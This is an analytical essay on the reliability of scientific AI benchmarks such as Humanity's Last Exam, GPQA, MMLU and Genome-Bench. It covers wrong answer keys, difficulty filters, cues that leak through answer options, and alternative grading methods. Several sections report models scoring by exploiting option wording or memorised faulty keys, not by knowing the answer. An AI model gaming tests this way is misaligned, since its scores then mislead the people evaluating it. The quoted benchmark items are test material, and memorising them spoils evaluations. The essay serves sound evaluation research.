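Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls it obsolete to build benchmarks from text-only questions that are quick to answer, easy to grade and easier for experts than for models. This judgment concerns how well benchmarks distinguish between models, and GPQA no longer distinguishes between the best ones. Its scores do show that models surpass specialists at picking the right answer to hard, self-contained questions in the specialists' own fields. That ability is not trivial, but it is very different from being able to run an experiment.

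GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, solved 77% of the olympiad-style problems in OpenAI's newer benchmark, FrontierScience, but only 25% of the research tasks. Forty-five scientists wrote the research tasks, and a model graded the solutions against ten-point rubrics, counting seven or more points as correct. The 25% may understate GPT-5.2's ability because OpenAI discarded some tasks that its models had got right.

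### Questions chosen because models failed them

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) accepted only questions that passed that kind of selection. It collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and others with graduate degrees. A $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors wrote the question, the correct answer, a full solution and any distractors. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer.

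Leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, tried each question before anyone reviewed it. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Specialists then gave feedback on each of these, and the organizers and trained reviewers approved the final set.

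This procedure produces low scores by design, because it selects questions that models have already got wrong. At release, models scored between 2.7% and 13.4%, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter was partly responsible. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how far the models were from experts in general.

The filter also biases comparisons between models, because it most reduces the scores of the models used in it. The two highest scores came from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which were not used in the filtering. But both were also strong reasoning models, and Grok 2, which was not used either, scored only 3.0%, so the filter can't explain the whole difference.

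The most serious effect of selecting for difficulty is that it can raise the share of questions with a wrong answer key, even if contributors are no less careful. When a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the difficulty test. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed. That would be 2,100 questions, or 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers.

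The reviewers could not be expected to catch all of these, since they did not have to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. Before release, Phan and colleagues had experts audit a sample of 200 questions, then removed or revised others with similar faults. From a second sample of 200, they estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. After release, they paid for error reports, had students solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports an outside check of 99 physics questions, which found 16 answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

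The filter also affects the subject matter. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. Most models would have answered incorrectly in early 2025, although few ornithologists would need to reason about it. Other questions draw on contributors' own experiments, including results that are hard to find in the literature. Even so, Phan and colleagues say that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions but not, by itself, an ability to do research.

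### The sources side by side

The ratings below are for typical cases, and a careful maker can improve on most of them.

| Source | Closeness to daily work | Reliability of the key | Exposure to contamination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams (MMLU, ScienceArena) | Low | High with official solutions, lower for practice sites | High, except for a brand-new exam | Low, plus any expert checking |
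| Textbooks (SciBench) | Low | High for widely used books | Moderate, as solutions spread online | Low |
| Mixed collections (SciKnowEval, MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA) | Mostly low | Depends on how much experts review | High | Low if models write the items, high if experts rework them |
| Commissioned experts (GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam) | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low at first, rising after release | High |
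| Forum threads (Genome-Bench) | High in the thread, lower in the item | Uncertain, often one person's reply | High, with the archive public since 2013 | Low |

A standard textbook problem has a more reliable answer than a question commissioned from experts, because many people have already solved it. Commissioned questions are deliberately hard, and specialists disagree about questions near the limit of what they know. However, commissioned questions can be closer to practice when the makers ask for that, as with LAB-Bench, a set of more than 2,400 questions about practical biology research.

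Forums add questions that somebody needed answered. Many are too ordinary for a commissioned test. DHC's failed digestion, which probably lacked only DTT, would have had little chance of getting into Humanity's Last Exam, because a search for the current protocol could have solved it. Yet finding out that a protocol is obsolete is part of laboratory work. Forum questions also come with missing facts and mistaken assumptions, which exam writers and commissioned experts try to eliminate.

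Genome-Bench lacks several checks that the other benchmarks have. It recruited specialists to answer some items, but apparently to provide a human score, not to correct the answer key. The paper describes no equivalent of GPQA's test of whether people outside the field can find the answers with a search engine, or of SuperGPQA's review of questions where strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Humanity's Last Exam also keeps a private set of questions to detect models that have learned the public ones.

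At SuperGPQA's rate of half an hour per question, one expert could review all 661 Genome-Bench test items in about 330 hours. A first pass over only the items where models agree on an answer that differs from the key would take much less time. The reviewer would sometimes need the original thread for details of the experimental setup. Keeping only the items on which experts agree, as GPQA Diamond does, would make the key more reliable, but it would also discard the questions that CRISPR researchers still argue about.

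## Whether the keyed answer is right

Each keyed answer in Genome-Bench comes from one person's reply in a forum thread. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the reply, and GPT-4o restated it as one of five options. The keyed answer can be wrong because the original reply was wrong or because a model changed its meaning. It can also be right only for the laboratory that asked, or have become outdated since 2014.

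Figures on outdated advice come mostly from programming. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged that 58.4% of the obsolete answers they studied were probably already out of date when posted, and found that users had updated only 20.5% of them. Laboratory methods change more slowly than software, but nobody can edit an email after sending it to a mailing list. The old lentiCRISPRv2 protocol that left out DTT misled people in this way.

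### Keys that a specialist could dispute

Yin and colleagues illustrate their format with a question about a common way of modifying plants. The bacterium *Agrobacterium* carries a plasmid called a binary vector and transfers one marked stretch of it, the T-DNA, into the plant's genome. The rest of the plasmid, the backbone, is supposed to stay behind, but the questioner wanted to know whether some of it might get in too. This matters for a "cisgenic" plant, whose added genes should come only from the same or a closely related species. The keyed answer is that backbone "typically inserts into the plant genome", and one distractor is that this happens only in rare cases.

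Nicolia, Ferradini and colleagues (2017), in *An Insight into T-DNA Integration Events in Medicago sativa*, found backbone in 11 of 37 alfalfa plants (29.7%) and collected published rates for 17 other species. Every reported rate was above 50% in five of these species, including strawberry (67–90%) and tobacco (75–80%), and below 50% in seven, including canola (15%) and creeping bentgrass (3%). The ranges for the other five include 50%.

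The rate of backbone insertion depends on the vector as well as the species. Nicolia and colleagues list a rate of 72% for potato, but *An Agrobacterium tumefaciens EHA105-Based GAANTRY Recipient Strain Generates High-Quality Transgenic Arabidopsis* reports 26.5% for potato with a different binary vector. In cassava, *Studies on Pure Mlb® (Multiple Left Border) Technology* reports backbone in 79% of plants with a standard vector and 34% with a vector that had three copies of the sequence marking the end of the T-DNA instead of one.

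A good answer would therefore be "often, depending on the plant and the vector, so test your plants". The keyed answer is closer to that than "only in rare cases" is, and a knowledgeable person would probably choose it. But it is false for alfalfa or canola, and the error matters in practice because, at alfalfa's rate, about seven plants in ten have no backbone, so a breeder can screen a handful and keep a clean one. The stored explanation also contains the word "typically", which may have come from the expert or from GPT-4 Turbo's summary. The item is in the training set, so it can't lower a test score, but it rewards a model for repeating the overstatement.

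Item 109 has a distractor that is as good as the key. The question is which marker to use in cells that already resist the antibiotics blasticidin and puromycin. The next vector also carries puromycin resistance, so it needs a different marker to show which cells have taken it up. The questioner asks for "another common selectable marker", or whether to screen for GFP, a protein that glows green. The key is "Use GFP selection if available."

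Hygromycin resistance, option c, is a standard marker that works independently of the other two, and it directly answers the first half of the question. The words "if available" suggest that the person who replied was thinking of what this laboratory had. A group with a GFP vector and a cell sorter might well prefer GFP, while a group without a sorter would do better with hygromycin. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B chose hygromycin, sensibly explaining that using puromycin a second time would cause trouble, and got no credit. After training, it chose GFP, which was also acceptable, and its score went up.

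The keyed answer to item 29, on "superhuman abilities", is spider genes, but the item has no right answer. The original exchange was probably a joke. The untrained model chose antibiotic resistance genes from bacteria because scientists understand them well. The trained model chose spider genes because they are a familiar idea from science fiction, which is a good guess about where the key came from but has nothing to do with gene editing.

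Two other sample items have keys that look like stray remarks from the thread. In a question about fruit flies, the key begins "No, if I design homology arm just a few bases away", which sounds like the questioner thinking aloud. In a question about mouse embryos, the key is "I know from the Xenopus field that a polyA signal is sufficient". That advice comes from work on *Xenopus*, a frog, though it may well hold for mice.

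These examples show what kinds of error occur, but not how common they are. Apart from the T-DNA question, Yin and colleagues printed them to show what Qwen2.5-7B got right only after training. That selection probably overrepresents bad keys, since a model that reasons soundly will tend to be marked wrong when the key is bad. Measuring the rate would take a random sample. If specialists checked 100 random test items and found ten bad keys, the true share would probably lie between about 5% and 18%.

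### Audits of other benchmarks

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) did this kind of checking for MMLU in *Are We Done with MMLU?* They had 14 experts recheck 100 random questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, using the original source where they could find it. The experts first judged whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option was the keyed one. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions failed at least one of these checks. For MMLU as a whole, whose subjects differ in size, Gema and colleagues estimated an error rate of 6.49%.

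Some subjects are much worse than the average. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had a fault, including 33% with the wrong key, 14% that were unclear, and 4% with more than one correct option. One faulty item presented sending the American army to West Africa as a way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of the questions with wrong keys were easy, and most of these came from a virology textbook, so the mistakes probably arose when someone copied the answers. In college chemistry, conversion errors turned part of some questions into option A and dropped option D. Such errors can occur even when the source is reliable, and Genome-Bench's material goes through a longer conversion than MMLU's did.

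Even an exam's own answer key can be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question on which at most one model matched the key. It confirmed two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam, and none in two other exams. This check takes little work, but it would miss any wrong key that two or more models also chose.

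Published error rates for Humanity's Last Exam are higher and more contested. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the biology and chemistry questions. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its review.

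In response, Phan and colleagues revised their paper and ran their own check, which put the rate at about 18%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. "Misleading" covers more than "wrong", and contributors could use unpublished results, so an answer might contradict the literature and still be correct. But even the lower figure is more than one question in six. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version that *Nature* published in January, still describes every question as having a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

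Verification has turned out to be hard. The reviewers in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* closely checked their physics questions before they began labelling models' solutions. They then had to drop another 11 of the 90 questions in their main study, some because the physics was ill-posed or inconsistent.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, is the most thorough correction so far. Specialists separately judged the question, answer and worked solution of all 2,500 items, and several models attempted each item eight times. Only 668 items passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and a final group of experts settled on a version. This produced 1,143 repaired items and left 689 whose validity remained uncertain.

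Fewer than 73% of the keys were wrong, because many repairs affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring. The models' scores allow a better estimate. On text-only items where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. On all text-only items it rose 10 points, from 33.4% to 43.3%. If its results on the other items stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the total, and the scores of most other models give the same result. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the key that the reviewers thought worth correcting.

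Some of the gain may be artificial, because models helped to flag faults and suggest repairs, which could have biased the new keys towards answers that models tend to give. But experts made the final decisions, and gains this large are hard to explain unless many of the old keys were wrong. The models had also been much too confident on the faulty items. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 on the changed items. A model's confident disagreement with a key is therefore a useful sign that the key needs checking.

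### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose that a share *e* of the keys are wrong, and that a model picks the truly correct option with probability *p*. On items with a sound key, it scores *p*. On the others it gets credit only if it happens to choose the wrong option that the makers marked as correct. If the chance of that is *c*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *e*) + *ec*.

With *e* = 10% and *p* = 95%, the first term is 85.5%. If the model's mistakes fall evenly on the other four options, *c* is 5% divided by four, or 1.25%, and the second term adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore scores about 85.6%.

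The same calculation for other models, still with 10% of the keys wrong, gives:

| True accuracy | Expected score | Points lost | Share of apparent mistakes that fall on wrongly keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.0% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 80% | 72.5% | 7.5 | 35% |
| 95% | 85.6% | 9.4 | 69% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 10.0 | 100% |

Wrong keys lower the best models' scores the most, because those models give the most correct answers that can be marked wrong. The last column matters more for anyone studying the errors. Most of a 60% model's apparent mistakes are real, so reading them is a good way to learn where it goes wrong. For a 95% model, more than two-thirds of the apparent mistakes come from faults in the key, and someone who treated them all as real would conclude that the model still had much to learn.

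Wrong keys may do little harm to comparisons between models that score in the middle of the scale. The models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored between 20% and 40% on the original Humanity's Last Exam, and the corrections raised all their scores but left their order essentially unchanged. When models score near the top, however, a few questions can decide their order, and a large share of the questions that these models still miss may be flawed.

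Wrong keys also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model can score above 90% only by matching some of the wrong keys, which might happen by chance or because they were in its training data. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on MMLU's faulty questions as on the sound ones, and suggested that the models had memorized the faulty ones.

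Wrong keys lower the score that an expert can reach, so a model's high score limits how many keys could be wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, so at most about 4% of those keys can be wrong, unless the model has picked up the same errors. On Genome-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.0%, the highest of the commercial models that Yin and colleagues tested, which puts the limit at 21%. The error rate could therefore be as high as the 18% that Phan and colleagues found in their own check of Humanity's Last Exam. It could even exceed 21%, because the forum archive is public and DeepSeek-R1 may have learned some bad advice from it. Yin and colleagues' own system scored 81.1%, but only after training on keys from the same forum, which could teach a model the forum's habits along with its knowledge.

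A key can also be neither right nor wrong, a case the analysis above leaves out. Item 109, for example, has two equally good options, so an ideal specialist would pick the keyed one about half the time. Twenty such items in a hundred would lower that specialist's score by about as much as ten wrong keys, and changing the keys would not help.

### Scoring against a panel of experts

Medical educators have a method for questions on which competent people disagree. In the script concordance test, which Bernard Charlin and colleagues in Canada introduced around 2000, a candidate reads a short, deliberately incomplete case and a possible diagnosis or treatment. The candidate then learns one new fact and rates how it affects that option, on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). The "scripts" are the patterns of illness that experienced doctors are thought to remember.

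A panel of experienced doctors, often 10 to 20 of them, takes the test first. No single answer is keyed, because each answer earns credit according to how many panelists chose it. The most popular answer gets one point. Any other answer gets the number of panelists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one.

Forum threads would suit this format. One item could use Simon's bacteria, which grew on plates but not in broth. The hypothesis could be that the strain grows slowly, and the new fact could be that nothing has changed after 30 hours. If six of ten specialists chose −2, three chose −1 and one chose 0, those answers would earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points, and the two positive answers would earn nothing. The item would test whether a model changes its rating of a hypothesis after a new result, which is the part of troubleshooting that Genome-Bench's conversion leaves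 out.

The scoring rule would also work for existing items. If twelve specialists answered item 109 and six chose hygromycin, four GFP and two a red fluorescent protein, a model would get one point for hygromycin, two-thirds of a point for GFP and one-third for the red protein. Yin and colleagues set a pace of 35 questions an hour for their own human test. At that pace, each specialist would need about 19 hours to answer all 661 test items.

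Critics of the method object first that a panel can agree on a wrong answer. If most members share an outdated belief, the one member who has read the latest paper earns the least credit. The scoring can also be incoherent. When a panel splits, two candidates may get credit for contradictory answers, one saying that a finding makes a diagnosis more likely and the other that it makes it less likely. If ten panelists split evenly among the five answers, every answer earns full marks and the item measures nothing.

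Candidates can also game the scale. Panelists' answers tend to cluster around the middle, so a candidate who avoids the ends can collect partial credit without thinking about the case. In 2013, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage used data from a published test to show in *Medical Education* that someone who chose the midpoint for every item would have outscored most of the real candidates. Training would quickly push a language model toward that strategy. Test makers can reduce the problem by choosing items on which the panel favors the ends of the scale about as often as the middle.

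A panel is most useful where the right choice depends on judgment, as it does between hygromycin and GFP. How often vector backbone gets into a plant's genome can be measured, so a reviewer with the plant literature could correct that key in an afternoon. For the question about spider genes, the panel would need a sixth option for saying that the question should not be in the test.

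## What the answer options give away

Even when the answer marked correct is right, a model can pick it without being able to answer the question. A scientist on the forum has to come up with an answer, while a model taking a multiple-choice test only has to tell the correct answer from a few incorrect ones, and sometimes it can do that from the wording of the options alone.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

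*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines free-response and multiple-choice tests. Let *Q* be a question and *A* the set of all its correct answers. In a free-response test, the model sees only *Q* and must write a response that belongs to *A*. In a multiple-choice test, it sees *Q*, one correct answer *a* from *A*, and several wrong answers. It must pick out *a* but doesn't need to be able to write it.

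Anyone who can reliably judge a single proposed answer can also solve multiple-choice items by judging each option separately. The reverse is not true, because a person choosing among options can rely on one of them being correct. A scientist with a failed experiment has no such guarantee. When DHC's enzyme did not cut the plasmid, DHC had no list of five possible causes that included the missing DTT.

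### Accuracy with the question hidden

Choices-only accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly from the options alone. To measure it, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the correct answer from the options in one part of a benchmark, then tested it on items it had not seen. It scored 39% on MMLU, where random guessing among four options gives 25%. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro and 34% on SuperGPQA, where guessing gives 10% on each.

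These figures are easier to compare after a standard correction for guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share *x* of the items and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, its score will be *s* = *x* + (1 − *x*)/*k*, so *x* = (*ks* − 1)/(*k* − 1).

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices-only accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
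| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

With five options, as in Genome-Bench, the correction becomes (*s* − 0.2)/0.8. This lowers DeepSeek-R1's score on that benchmark from 79% to about 74%. The correction never changes the order of the models. It is too lenient if a model can rule out some of the options, because its guesses will then be right more than one time in five.

Some of the cues are easy to see. In an MMLU-Pro question about what bacterial cells lack, the correct option lists six structures and is much longer than any other. In a question about entropy, nine options are in joules per kelvin and the correct one is just "0". Results like these show that the cues exist, but not that a model relies on them when it can also read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B answered only 23% of the MMLU-Pro items correctly from the options alone.

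Model-written distractors seem to make the problem worse. The corrected figure rises from 19% for MMLU to 34% for MMLU-Pro, which has extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. When a language model wrote both the questions and the options for an imitation of MMLU, choices-only accuracy reached 61%. This is probably because distractors reflect their writer's habits, such as a typical length, sentence pattern or kind of caution. If the correct answer comes from a different source, each extra distractor makes it easier to spot.

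By contrast, *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) found that most models prompted without training on the options did worse on MMLU-Pro's options than on MMLU's, after correction. Nearly all still beat chance. So the extra cues may mainly help a model that has trained on the same kind of item. That is a concern for Genome-Bench, which comes with a training set from the same pipeline as its test questions.

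### The expert's voice among GPT-4o's options

GPT-4o had access to the expert's reply when it wrote the five options for each Genome-Bench item, so it could have written them all in the same style. It apparently did so in the PAM item, but other items kept some of the expert's own style.

Item 58 is a request for the complete sequence of the original LentiCRISPR plasmid. Four of the options read like quiz answers: the sequence is proprietary, on a university website, open only to registered researchers, or in the supplement to the original paper. The fifth is "Here you go!" followed by a web address. A reader who knew nothing about CRISPR could pick it without seeing the question, because it is the only option that sounds like a reply to somebody. After training, Qwen2.5-7B also picked it and generated the explanation that the sequence was available "through the provided link", although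 the only link it had was the one in that option.

Item 71 requires more biology. An mRNA molecule usually needs a tail of repeated adenines, the poly(A) tail, to stay stable in a cell and be translated into protein. A laboratory can add the tail in a test tube before injecting Cas9 mRNA into a mouse embryo, or it can include a signal in the sequence and rely on the cell to add the tail. The questioner asked whether anyone had tried the second approach. The answer marked correct is "I know from the Xenopus field that a polyA signal is sufficient".

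The expert's answer is the only option in the first person, and the only one in which the method simply works. One distractor concerns whether the signal needs modifications "to function in Xenopus", although the question is about mice and never mentions frogs. GPT-4o evidently took Xenopus from the expert's answer, so a test-taker who notices that two options mention it can narrow five options to two. The trained Qwen model began its explanation with "I have knowledge from the Xenopus field".

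The ten sample items that Yin and colleagues printed contain fifty options. Only two use the word "I", and both are correct answers. Length is a weaker cue. The correct answer is the longest option in four of the ten items, compared with the two expected by chance, and in two of those four it is longest by only one or two characters.

Ten items are too few to estimate how common such cues are, and the sample includes only items that Qwen got right after training but not before. If training taught the model to recognize how experts write, items like 58 and 71 would be overrepresented in the sample. Recognizing that style in the correct answers may also account for some of the paper's main result, an 18-point rise in Qwen's score after training, from 58.9% to 76.9%.

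### How to test Genome-Bench without its questions

Nobody appears to have published a choices-only test of Genome-Bench, and Yin and colleagues report none. It would be cheap to run:

1. Hide the questions in all 661 test items and have several strong models choose from the options alone.
2. Show each item five times, with the key in a different position each time.
3. Train a small model on the options of the 2,671 training items, as Chandak and colleagues did, and test it on the 661.
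4. Reword all five options of each item in one neutral style and repeat the test.
5. Ask each model to guess the hidden question, and compare its guess with the real one.

The second step removes the effect of position bias. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, a study of legal exam questions, Ovcharov (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B chose option A on 92% of items when it wasn't given the question. It scored 29%, above the 25% expected by chance, because A was the most common correct answer. If the correct answer takes each of the five positions in turn, a model that doesn't use the content will average exactly 20%, whichever positions it favors.

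With 661 items shown once, random guessing would usually score between about 17% and 23%, so even a modest leak would show up. The full rotation takes 3,305 short prompts per model. The fourth step would show how much the score depends on the expert's writing style. It would also help with contamination, since a model might recognize a sentence from its training data.

Deleting every item that one model can answer without seeing the question can leave items that other models can still answer that way. Ovcharov tried this screening on 11,990 four-option items from the exam for appeal-court judges in Ukraine. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options for each item, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov removed the items it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, with the questions still hidden, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in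 the screening, scored 52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49%.

Fourteen of the eighteen models Ovcharov tested on the screened set scored within about three points of what their preference for certain answer positions would produce. So most models gained almost nothing from the leak, while the best ones gained a lot. Screening Genome-Bench with a model from 2025 would be weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 gets its score.

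How much the options give away also depends on their format. Ovcharov found no leak in LEXam, a legal benchmark whose options refer to statements in the question by number, such as "i and iii". Genome-Bench's options are mostly complete statements, which can hint at the answer even without the question.

### When a model works out the missing question

Choosing the correct option without seeing the question can reflect real knowledge. One question in the Ukrainian exam is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "various everyday transactions". A lawyer could choose correctly without the question, because only the first is a phrase from the civil code.

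In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options, but not the questions, for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 56% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. They then sorted the models' written explanations by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. On ARC, the reconstructed question matched the real one in 83% of the cases where the model chose correctly and 9% of the cases where it didn't.

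The PAM item would allow the same inference. All its options concern changing the PAM on a repair template, so the missing question is obvious, and someone who knows how Cas9 works can answer it. Answering item 58 requires no such knowledge. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026), a tool for finding faulty items, applies this distinction by counting an item as having a shortcut only if models choose the correct answer from the options alone but guess the missing question incorrectly.

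Models' explanations of their choices are fairly weak evidence, because they may not describe how the models chose. A high choices-only score on Genome-Bench would mean that the options often reveal what the problem is, which the person answering on the forum had to work out. It would not by itself prove that the items are worthless.

### Grading free answers by matching

Removing the answer options removes their cues but leaves free-text answers to grade. In answer matching, a second model checks whether each answer is equivalent to a reference answer. This is usually easier than judging an answer without one, because the second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

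Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check by rule. They graded Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and used Scott's π to measure how well each way of grading agreed with the program, problem by problem. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Grading method | Agreement with the program |
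|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

About 85% of the errors in ordinary multiple choice were credit for problems that the model could not solve unaided.

No program can check most answers in MMLU-Pro or GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from four models on each benchmark by hand. They kept only the questions that had a single correct answer and were specific enough to answer without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. On these questions, the best matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, while multiple-choice grading agreed with the humans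 much less. The graders and the matching models both relied on the reference answers, so an incorrect reference answer would have misled both.

The new format also changed which models ranked highest. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output dropped considerably, while GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. A laboratory that chose a model by its multiple-choice rank could have picked one that was worse at answering questions. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best model got 60%.

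People usually defend multiple choice because it is cheap and always gives the same answer the same score. The cost argument is now weaker. Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. Consistency is a better argument, although swapping one matching model for another did not significantly change the rankings. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

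The larger obstacle for Genome-Bench is that many items have no single correct answer. A model that answered item 58 by pointing to the repository Addgene would be helpful but would not match the web address in the answer key. On item 71, a specialist with mouse data would give a better answer than the analogy with frogs, but could also be marked wrong. Some items would work if rewritten. The PAM item, for example, could ask "Why might you change the PAM on a repair template?", which has a clear answer. Troubleshooting questions would often need several reference answers or a rubric.

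### Reasoning before and after the options appear

Another approach keeps the options but delays them. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with five ways of presenting a question:

- the options alone;
- the question alone;
- the question and options together;
- the question first, with the options only after the model had reasoned;
- the question with "none of the above" in place of one option.

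Multiple-choice scores remained a good proxy for free-text performance as long as the models reasoned before they saw the options. When models with more than about 50 billion parameters saw the options first, they scored 30 to 40 points higher than they did on the question alone.

Blind guessing can't explain a gap of that size. A model that gets 60% in free text would reach only 70% on four-option items by guessing the rest. Working out an answer and then picking the nearest option isn't the main explanation either. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, did that in only about 23% of the cases where they were right with options and wrong without them. Part of the gap may come from grading, because the program that checked the free-text answers could have rejected some correct ones for their form. But the models also beat chance when shown only the options, without the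 question, and faulty free-text grading can't explain that.

Yin and colleagues showed models the question and the options together and told them to explain before choosing, the same arrangement in which Raman and colleagues found the inflated scores. Delaying the options would be simple, but reasoning models tend to start reasoning again as soon as they see them. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a way to avoid this on BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. An AI agent wrote an open answer, and a second model that saw only this answer and the options picked the option that matched it.

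Options can also lower a score. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, removed them from HiToM, which tests whether models can track where characters in a story believe an object is. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 62.9% in its reasoning mode, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% without it. When options were shown, the reasoning models often looked for a justification for each one instead of following the story.

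These tasks are far from laboratory science, and their free responses are easy to grade because the answers are places named in the story. The same study used two other benchmarks with more open questions, such as why one child smiled at another. Hiding the options during the reasoning didn't help on those benchmarks, because the models often reached a sensible answer that wasn't on the list. Many forum questions are open in the same way. For a failed culture, a model might suggest a good test that isn't among the five options.

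### Cueing in human exams

Teachers knew about these effects long before language models existed. Frederick Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a quick alternative to grading essays, and later warned that tests built on them reduced learning to finding shortcuts.

Medical educators call this effect cueing, and they have measured it by giving students the same questions with and without options. Schuwirth, van der Vleuten and Donkers (1996), in *A Closer Look at Cueing Effects in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that options led some students to a correct answer they had not produced themselves and drew others away from one they had. Sam and colleagues (2019) reported in *BMJ Open* that final-year students at 20 UK medical schools scored substantially higher with five options than when they had to write a very short answer. The 1996 findings are closer to the mixed results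 for models, with gains on most benchmarks and losses on HiToM, but the 2019 study is better evidence that options raise scores overall.

Exam writers have rules to limit cueing. For example, options should be of the same kind and fit the grammar of the question. Writers often break these rules. Balepur and colleagues used 4,123 existing labels, each recording whether a university exam question broke a particular writing rule. About 7% of the labels recorded a violation. Since there were 19 rules, that averages more than one broken rule per question.

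A model can learn a test writer's habits better than a student who sees only a few past papers. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,671 Genome-Bench items, seeing each one twice, with a reward for each correct answer letter.

### What the repairs achieve

Most repairs make multiple-choice tests harder, but few make them better at measuring whether a model can produce an answer. The most common repair is to add distractors. Balepur and colleagues found that those added in MMLU-Pro lowered accuracy as intended, but some were implausible and others were also correct. Rewriting distractors can also overcorrect. When Ovcharov tried it, accuracy from the choices alone fell to 17%, well below the 25% expected by chance, which a test-taker can still exploit by avoiding the option that looks right.

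In a multi-select question, any number of options may be correct, so the model has to judge each one separately. As a rough indication of the benefit, judging options separately on MATH raised agreement with free-response grading from 0.26 to 0.43, still far below answer matching. The model's overall accuracy was about 50% with this format, close to the 52% from answer matching. A format can therefore give nearly the right average accuracy while misgrading many individual problems.

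Including "None of the above" removes the guarantee that one of the other options is correct. Raman and colleagues substituted it for the correct answer in one question out of *k*, and for a distractor in the others. Accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points for most models that had already reasoned about the question. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none" in only 58% of the cases where it was correct, but in just 6% of the cases where it was wrong. Item 109 in Genome-Bench has "None of the above" as a distractor, but a single such option does little good unless "none" is sometimes the correct answer.

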